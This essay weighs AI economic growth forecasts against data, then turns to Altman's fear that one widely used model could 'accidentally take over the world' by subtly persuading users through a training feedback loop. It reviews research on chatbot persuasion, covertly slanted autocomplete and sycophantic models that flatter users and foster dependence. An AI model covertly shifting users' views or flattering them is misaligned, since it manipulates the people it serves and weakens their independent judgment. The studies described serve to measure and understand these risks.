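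By their arithmetic, an economy that doubles in 15 years grows at 4.7% a year, and one that becomes ten times as rich in that time grows at 16.6%. An economy growing at Cowen's 2.5% becomes 45% richer over the same period, compared with 35% at 2%. Even Moll and Imas's baseline of 4 to 5% would therefore be an enormous change. They have also bet that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033, but they could win that bet even if growth turned out to be far from their baseline.

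### Where Cowen's 2.5% falls

Jones helped build another set of scenarios at Anthropic. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) start from 2% growth without AI and calculate what happens by 2030 under different assumptions about how many tasks AI can do, how widely people use it and how much it helps. They assign no probabilities to the results.

| Source | Assumption | Annual growth |
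|---|---|---|
| Cowen | People and institutions adapt slowly | 2.5% |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | AI affects 4% of work | 2.4% in 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | AI affects 12% of work | 5.4% in 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | AI affects 30% of work | 15.4% in 2030 |
| Moll and Imas | Some of the five conditions fail | 4 to 5% over 10 to 15 years |
| Jones and Tonetti | AI continues past patterns | 2.5% by 2075 |

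Cowen's forecast is close to the modest scenario, although he is far more optimistic about the technology than that scenario requires. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could be used for 14% of tasks and was actually used for a tenth of those, or 1.4% of work. By 2030, that share triples in the modest scenario and grows about twentyfold in the extreme one, which also leaves nearly 18% of cognitive workers unemployed.

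The scenarios leave out advanced robots, which could speed up growth, and financial crises, which could slow it. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some outside reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

Cowen's number is more typical among specialists in public finance. In a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) examine four scenarios. In three of them, AI adds half a percentage point a year to total factor productivity in private business, and in the fourth it adds a full point. The half-point case leaves GDP 16% higher after 30 years than it would otherwise be, which, like Cowen's number, is about half a point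 of extra growth a year. The Congressional Budget Office assumes that AI will add only a tenth of a point to business productivity growth over the next decade.

These calculations count against Cowen's view that such growth would be enough to manage the national debt. The budget office projects that federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP to 175% over three decades. Dynan and colleagues find that the half-point case would cut the final figure by 39 percentage points, so debt would still reach about 136% of GDP. They add that this reduction assumes Congress would let much of its spending shrink relative to the economy, which it has generally not done.

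### The interview's forecasts after a year

Altman's forecast that GPT-6 might bring a leap in science has held up well. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are for computers that many other results in computer science had relied on. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a machine-checked proof. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that one of its internal models had found the core of the company's own refutation with no human input. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, was proved in November, also with the help of AI.

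The results in biology are more modest but closer to a product. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) describes laboratory tests in which proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound to their targets, according to UA.News in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). A protein that binds to its target may lead to a drug, but the drug would still have to go through the trials that Cowen worries about.

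Altman's guess that 30% of the world would use ChatGPT each week by October 2026 was probably too high. That would have taken about 2.5 billion weekly users, and more than a billion people now use AI of any kind. His guess could be right only if that second figure is less than half the true number.

Altman's forecast that AI will run company divisions cannot be judged yet, since he allowed a small single-digit number of years. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how many hours they take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), it reported lengths of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, models would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in late 2028. But these are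 largely software tasks. Running a division often has no clear test of success, and it also involves persuasion and liability, for which Cowen expects companies to keep people.

Cowen forecast billion-dollar firms with two or three people by about spring 2028. The software seller Altman described to Axios would take in about $300,000 a year, which is a good living for one person but far short of a billion-dollar company.

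### From use at work to output

The pace of AI adoption is closer to Cowen's expectations than to Altman's. The Census Bureau found that 18% of American firms used AI in late 2025. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) put the share at a quarter in December 2026, and above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, but only 16% used it daily.

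According to McKinsey's *Growth favors the bold*, nearly 90% of companies in its global survey regularly use AI in at least one part of the business. The Census figure is much lower, probably because it gives small and large firms equal weight. Only 37% of McKinsey's respondents attributed any effect on operating profit to AI, and *The state of AI in 2026*, which McKinsey published in August, found no rise in that share. This fits Cowen's suspicion that employees are keeping much of the saved time for themselves, although competition could also be passing the gains to customers, as Altman expects.

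The growth figures do not yet show a boom. American GDP grew at an annual rate of 1.5% in the second quarter of 2026, below the market forecast of 2.1%, according to Huxiu's *AI正在重写经济增长* (2026). On the day of the release, the investor Cathie Wood predicted double-digit growth because the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that AI models process) had risen 25-fold in a year. Huxiu's article objects that GDP measures the value of output, not the amount of activity, and that AI may make much of what it produces cheaper. One weak quarter proves little either way, but Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, found no AI boom in the productivity data in October, and the economist Justin Wolfers was still waiting for one in late November, in *AI Won't Fix Our Debt* (2026).

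AI is also already raising GDP through the construction of data centres, which adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses the computers. Kotlikoff (2026), in *Torsten Slok Is Cautiously Bullish On AI*, says AI has been essentially the only driver of American growth in recent years, through investment and share prices. He reports that AI is on track to account for more than half of net domestic investment by 2028.

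Spending on data centres adds to growth only while it keeps rising. If it went from 2% to 3% of GDP in one year, it would add about a percentage point to growth that year, or less if companies imported the chips. If it then stayed at 3%, it would add almost nothing the next year. Growth from using AI would mean more output from the same workers and equipment, and could continue after construction slowed. Cowen and Altman disagree about growth from using AI, so a construction boom wouldn't show which of them is right.

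Messer expects the productivity figures to improve only once companies stop using AI to cut costs and start using it to build new things. This view has some historical support, since, as Jones points out, factories did not get the full benefit of electricity until their owners rearranged production around many small motors, and sometimes moved to new sites.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a broader version of this argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which would help explain why AI can settle famous problems in mathematics before it can run a finance department. In a July keynote, *What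 will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan allowed that recursive self-improvement might break the pattern, but said that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

The best evidence against such caution is that forecasters have often been too cautious. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters, people with a strong forecasting record, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

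Neither measure covers the whole economy. FrontierMath tests capability, and Cowen already agrees with the AI experts about that. The revenue is better evidence of diffusion because it shows that customers are willing to pay. But $100 billion equals only about a third of 1% of America's annual output of more than $30 trillion, and some of it comes from abroad.

### How long a half-point rise would take to detect

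Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups remain far apart because they start from different beliefs, and perhaps not because they disagree about AI. Growth figures will eventually force one side to change its view, but how soon depends on the size of AI's effect on growth.

Suppose growth in a typical year differs from its long-run average by about 1.5 percentage points. American growth since 1990 has varied slightly more than that, mainly because of the 2009 recession and the pandemic. Averaging over *n* years reduces the uncertainty to 1.5/√*n*. Statisticians commonly ask for an effect at least twice as large as this uncertainty. Detecting a half-point rise in growth then takes 36 years, even if the old growth rate is known exactly and each year is independent of the last. If growth varies by two points, it takes 64 years.

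A rise in annual growth from 2% to 4.5%, the middle of Moll and Imas's range, would take about two years to detect, while growth of 10% would be clear within the first year. The fast forecasts are therefore easier to test, though 2026 was too early to reject all of them. In the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, almost all of the divergence comes after 2027. If growth is still close to 2% in 2030, their extreme scenario will have been wrong, but GDP figures won't show whether AI has added Cowen's half a percentage point to annual growth or nothing.

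## Whether AI could change minds by accident

Near the end of the interview, Altman was the one worried about a large effect of AI, and Cowen doubted it. Cowen had asked about "LLM psychosis", a popular name for delusions that chatbots encourage. LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. According to the transcript from Conversations with Tyler, Altman called it "a very tiny thing, but not a zero thing" and moved on to a danger he thinks about more.

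Altman says most people who think about AI safety fear either that bad people will use AI to do great harm or that an AI will seize power on purpose. He finds it "much scarier" that AI models could "accidentally take over the world". In this scenario, the whole world talks to one model, which keeps learning from the world and subtly convinces people of something. This can be called accidental persuasion, because nobody intends it, including the AI.

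Someone once told Altman never to think he was immune to propaganda, because "they just haven't found the right thing for you yet". Cowen replied that, as a professor, he finds people "pretty hard to persuade", and that he worries about this less than many of his friends in AI do. Altman said he hoped Cowen was right.

Altman had worried about persuasion before. Krywko (2025) recalls in *Researchers find what makes AI chatbots politically persuasive* that about two years earlier, Altman had predicted AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it reached general intelligence. Accidental persuasion does not require superhuman skill, because even a weak influence could matter if it moved nearly everyone the same way. Cowen's classroom experience is evidence about how far one person can move another, but AI's effect also depends on how many people it moves in the same direction.

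### The delusions that Altman set aside

Ten days after the interview, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the company's first estimates of how common such cases are. In a given week, about 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups. Platformer calculated that, with more than 800 million weekly users, this amounts to 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others.

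On stage Altman had spoken of "a few basis points" of users, which was about right, since 0.07% is seven basis points. The estimates are rough. OpenAI warns that any test for something so rare will also flag many healthy people, and the clinicians who graded the model's responses agreed only 71 to 77% of the time. The figures also cover people who show symptoms while using ChatGPT, including many who would have been ill without it.

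These cases involve a large change in a few people, which a psychiatrist can often recognise from the conversation. OpenAI can therefore train its models to handle such conversations better, and it estimated that one update cut unsatisfactory responses in them by 65%. Accidental persuasion would be a small change in a great many people. Each conversation might look reasonable, so a reviewer would have nothing to mark as wrong.

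### How one model could move many people

Suppose a model leans slightly towards one answer to a disputed question because of something in its training data. Some users who ask it for summaries, advice and drafts move a little towards that answer. Their posts and their ratings of the model's responses then reflect this shift. Developers train the next version on those posts and ratings, and it leans slightly further in the same direction.

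The common direction matters because independent pushes mostly cancel out. If a thousand people each try to persuade a different listener, choose a side by tossing a coin, and move their listener by one point, the average movement across all the listeners will typically be about 1/√1000 of a point, or 3% of one persuader's push. If a single model talks to the same thousand listeners and moves each of them one point in the same direction, the average movement is a full point, and it would be the same with a billion listeners.

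Human persuaders are not fully independent, since newspapers, churches and television networks also push millions of people in one direction. Competition among chatbots would reduce their overall push, but by less than one might expect. Five equally popular models with unrelated leanings would typically have an average push about 45% (1/√5) as strong as a single model's. The reduction would be smaller still if the companies train on much the same text.

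In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) worked out when the feedback would trap a whole population in a false belief. In their model, one AI and *N* − 1 users all try to estimate the same unknown number. Each user makes noisy measurements, tells the AI what they believe, and receives a combination of everyone's beliefs. The users mistakenly treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, even though it partly consists of what they told it.

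Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's, where a weight of 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. One unit of confidence in the AI adds λ₂ units to each user. Each user then passes λ₁ of that back, so the original unit returns to the AI as

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this number is below 1, the echo fades and new measurements eventually lead everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, the echo grows every round until it overwhelms the new measurements, and the group becomes ever more certain of a wrong answer. With 100 users, this happens if both weights are above 0.1. This is close to what Altman described, because nobody chooses the wrong answer and it comes from chance errors in the early measurements.

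With hundreds of millions of users, the condition looks easy to meet only if the weight the AI gives each user doesn't shrink as their number grows. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to discount individual opinions as a group grows. If the AI did the same by giving each user a weight of 1/(*N* − 1), the condition would reduce to λ₂ > 1, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves. Many people might do so on a question about tax law, but probably far fewer would on abortion. The model also leaves out fact-checking and conversations between users, both of which could weaken the loop.

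The same paper includes a simulation in which 100 copies of a small GPT model played members of the public and consulted another copy as an authority. On all four topics tested, their opinions clustered near one extreme. But the researchers had told the copies how much to trust the authority, so the simulation can't test Cowen's objection that real people are stubborn.

### How far a chatbot can move people in one conversation

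The best measurements of people's stubbornness come from experiments in which researchers tell a chatbot to change someone's mind. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 British adults to talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. After conversations averaging nine minutes, people in the average condition were 9.4 points closer to the model's position on a 100-point scale than a control group.

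A month later, 36 to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, or three to four points. That is a lot for a short conversation, but the fading matters for Altman's argument. If a hypothetical model shifted its users' views by one point every month, and 40% of the accumulated shift survived into the next month, the total would level off at 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 points, however many years they used it. It could rise much further only if repetition made the shifts last longer, or if feedback into training made the monthly shift grow.

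Using ten times as much computing power in the first stage of training made models only about 1.6 points more persuasive, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Later training made more difference. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for the August 2024 version, and a smaller share of its factual claims were accurate. Outsiders cannot see what OpenAI changed between the two versions. If it was not trying to make the model more persuasive, a routine update accidentally increased the model's effect on people's views by more than a third.

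People moved less on questions they had already thought about. Before the 2024 American election, Lin and colleagues had 2,306 people talk with a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports a larger effect on people who opposed the chatbot's candidate. Even they moved only two or three points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of that shift remained after a month, according to Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. David Rand, who worked on this study and the British one, told Scientific American that the effect was not huge but bigger than that of political advertisements.

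The evidence that conversation gives AI a special advantage is mixed. In the British study, GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. But *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which long conversations and personalised messages did no better than one basic argument. If that result is more typical, a chatbot's main advantage over a leaflet is that so many people consult it.

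People resist a source they regard as partisan. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers asked ChatGPT to correct the economic misconceptions of 2,144 Americans. They first warned some participants that its training data favoured the opposing party, and one version of the warning included a photograph of Altman with a politician from that party. The warnings made ChatGPT less persuasive. But *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* found that AI-written messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average, with no significant difference when readers knew an AI had written them. So people may be wary of political opponents but not of machines, and an AI's accidental bias need not follow party lines.

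Opinions are also a poor guide to what people will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In the larger of two experiments, people were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than a control group that chatted about something neutral. The chatbot versions that changed the most opinions were not the ones that gained the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. This fits Cowen's view that minds are hard to change, but it also means a model could affect politics without changing many minds.

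These experiments are all closer to the first danger on Altman's list, the misuse of AI, because someone told the model to persuade. Researchers also paid participants for their attention, and Nature Asia (2025) points out that those in the election study knew the AI would try to persuade them.

### Influence that users do not notice

Writing assistants come closer to what Altman fears, since people use them to finish sentences, not to hear arguments. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side, and both their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards leaned that way.

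Members of the same team published a larger study in March 2026, which Dolan (2026) describes in detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the study's two experiments, 2,582 participants wrote short essays on subjects such as standardised tests and the death penalty. Slanted autocomplete suggestions moved their opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. That is about 12% of the scale's range, so the effect is at least as large as that of a typical chatbot arguing openly.

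In the first experiment, a plain list of the same arguments changed opinions less than the assistant did. About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, but their opinions shifted too. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the slant beforehand and told others afterwards, but neither made any difference.

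These results are a problem for Cowen's argument. A student who hears a professor argue knows that someone is trying to persuade him and can argue back, but most people in these experiments denied that the assistant had influenced them. However, the researchers deliberately slanted the assistant, and they did not test whether the new opinions lasted for weeks or months.

An ordinary assistant might have a slant that nobody chose. *Reactive Writers* (2026) notes that even apparently neutral models carry systematic political and moral biases. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,939 people write political paragraphs with and without AI. Readers who did not know which paragraphs were written with AI thought the writers who had used it were more opinionated, more competent and more privileged. Many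 writers objected to these distortions but preferred the AI's text even after learning of them.

Röttger and colleagues then trained models to distort less, and users were less willing to accept the results. A company that trains on its users' preferences could therefore strengthen a distortion without meaning to, which is the feedback in Altman's mechanism. But AI can make people sound more opinionated without shifting opinion in one direction. If it makes both supporters and opponents of a policy sound more certain, the average opinion may not change.

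Flattery has a similar effect. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence (2025)* found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a quarrel from their own lives, flattering answers left participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up. Participants also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again, which gives developers an incentive to make the next version more flattering.

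A flattering model mostly confirms what each user already thinks, so it would not lead everyone to the same opinion about taxes or immigration. But it could give a great many people the same habit of refusing to back down. Altman did not say what the model might convince everyone of, so his description fits a shared change in manners or self-confidence as well as it fits a shared political belief.

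### Evidence from ordinary use

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of the full loop in about 838,000 real conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT models over a year. They measured the variety in users' own messages that touched on morality, politics or religion. Variety fell more steeply after the website switched to each of three newer versions. Over the whole year, though, it fell among GPT-4 users and rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5.

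When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. They do not know what caused the drops and call the evidence preliminary. A new version of the chatbot may attract different tasks, and people can ask it about fewer subjects without holding a narrower range of beliefs.

None of these studies tests what Altman described, which is years of use by a large part of humanity while developers feed the results back into training. A nine-minute conversation cannot show whether small shifts add up or fade, and a year of chat records has no comparison group of people who didn't use the model. Qiu and colleagues think chatbot companies are best placed to find out, because they can randomly assign users to different versions and follow them for a long time. Outside researchers could use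 a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers, but that would test only how the model affects its users, not how users' changed views affect the next model.
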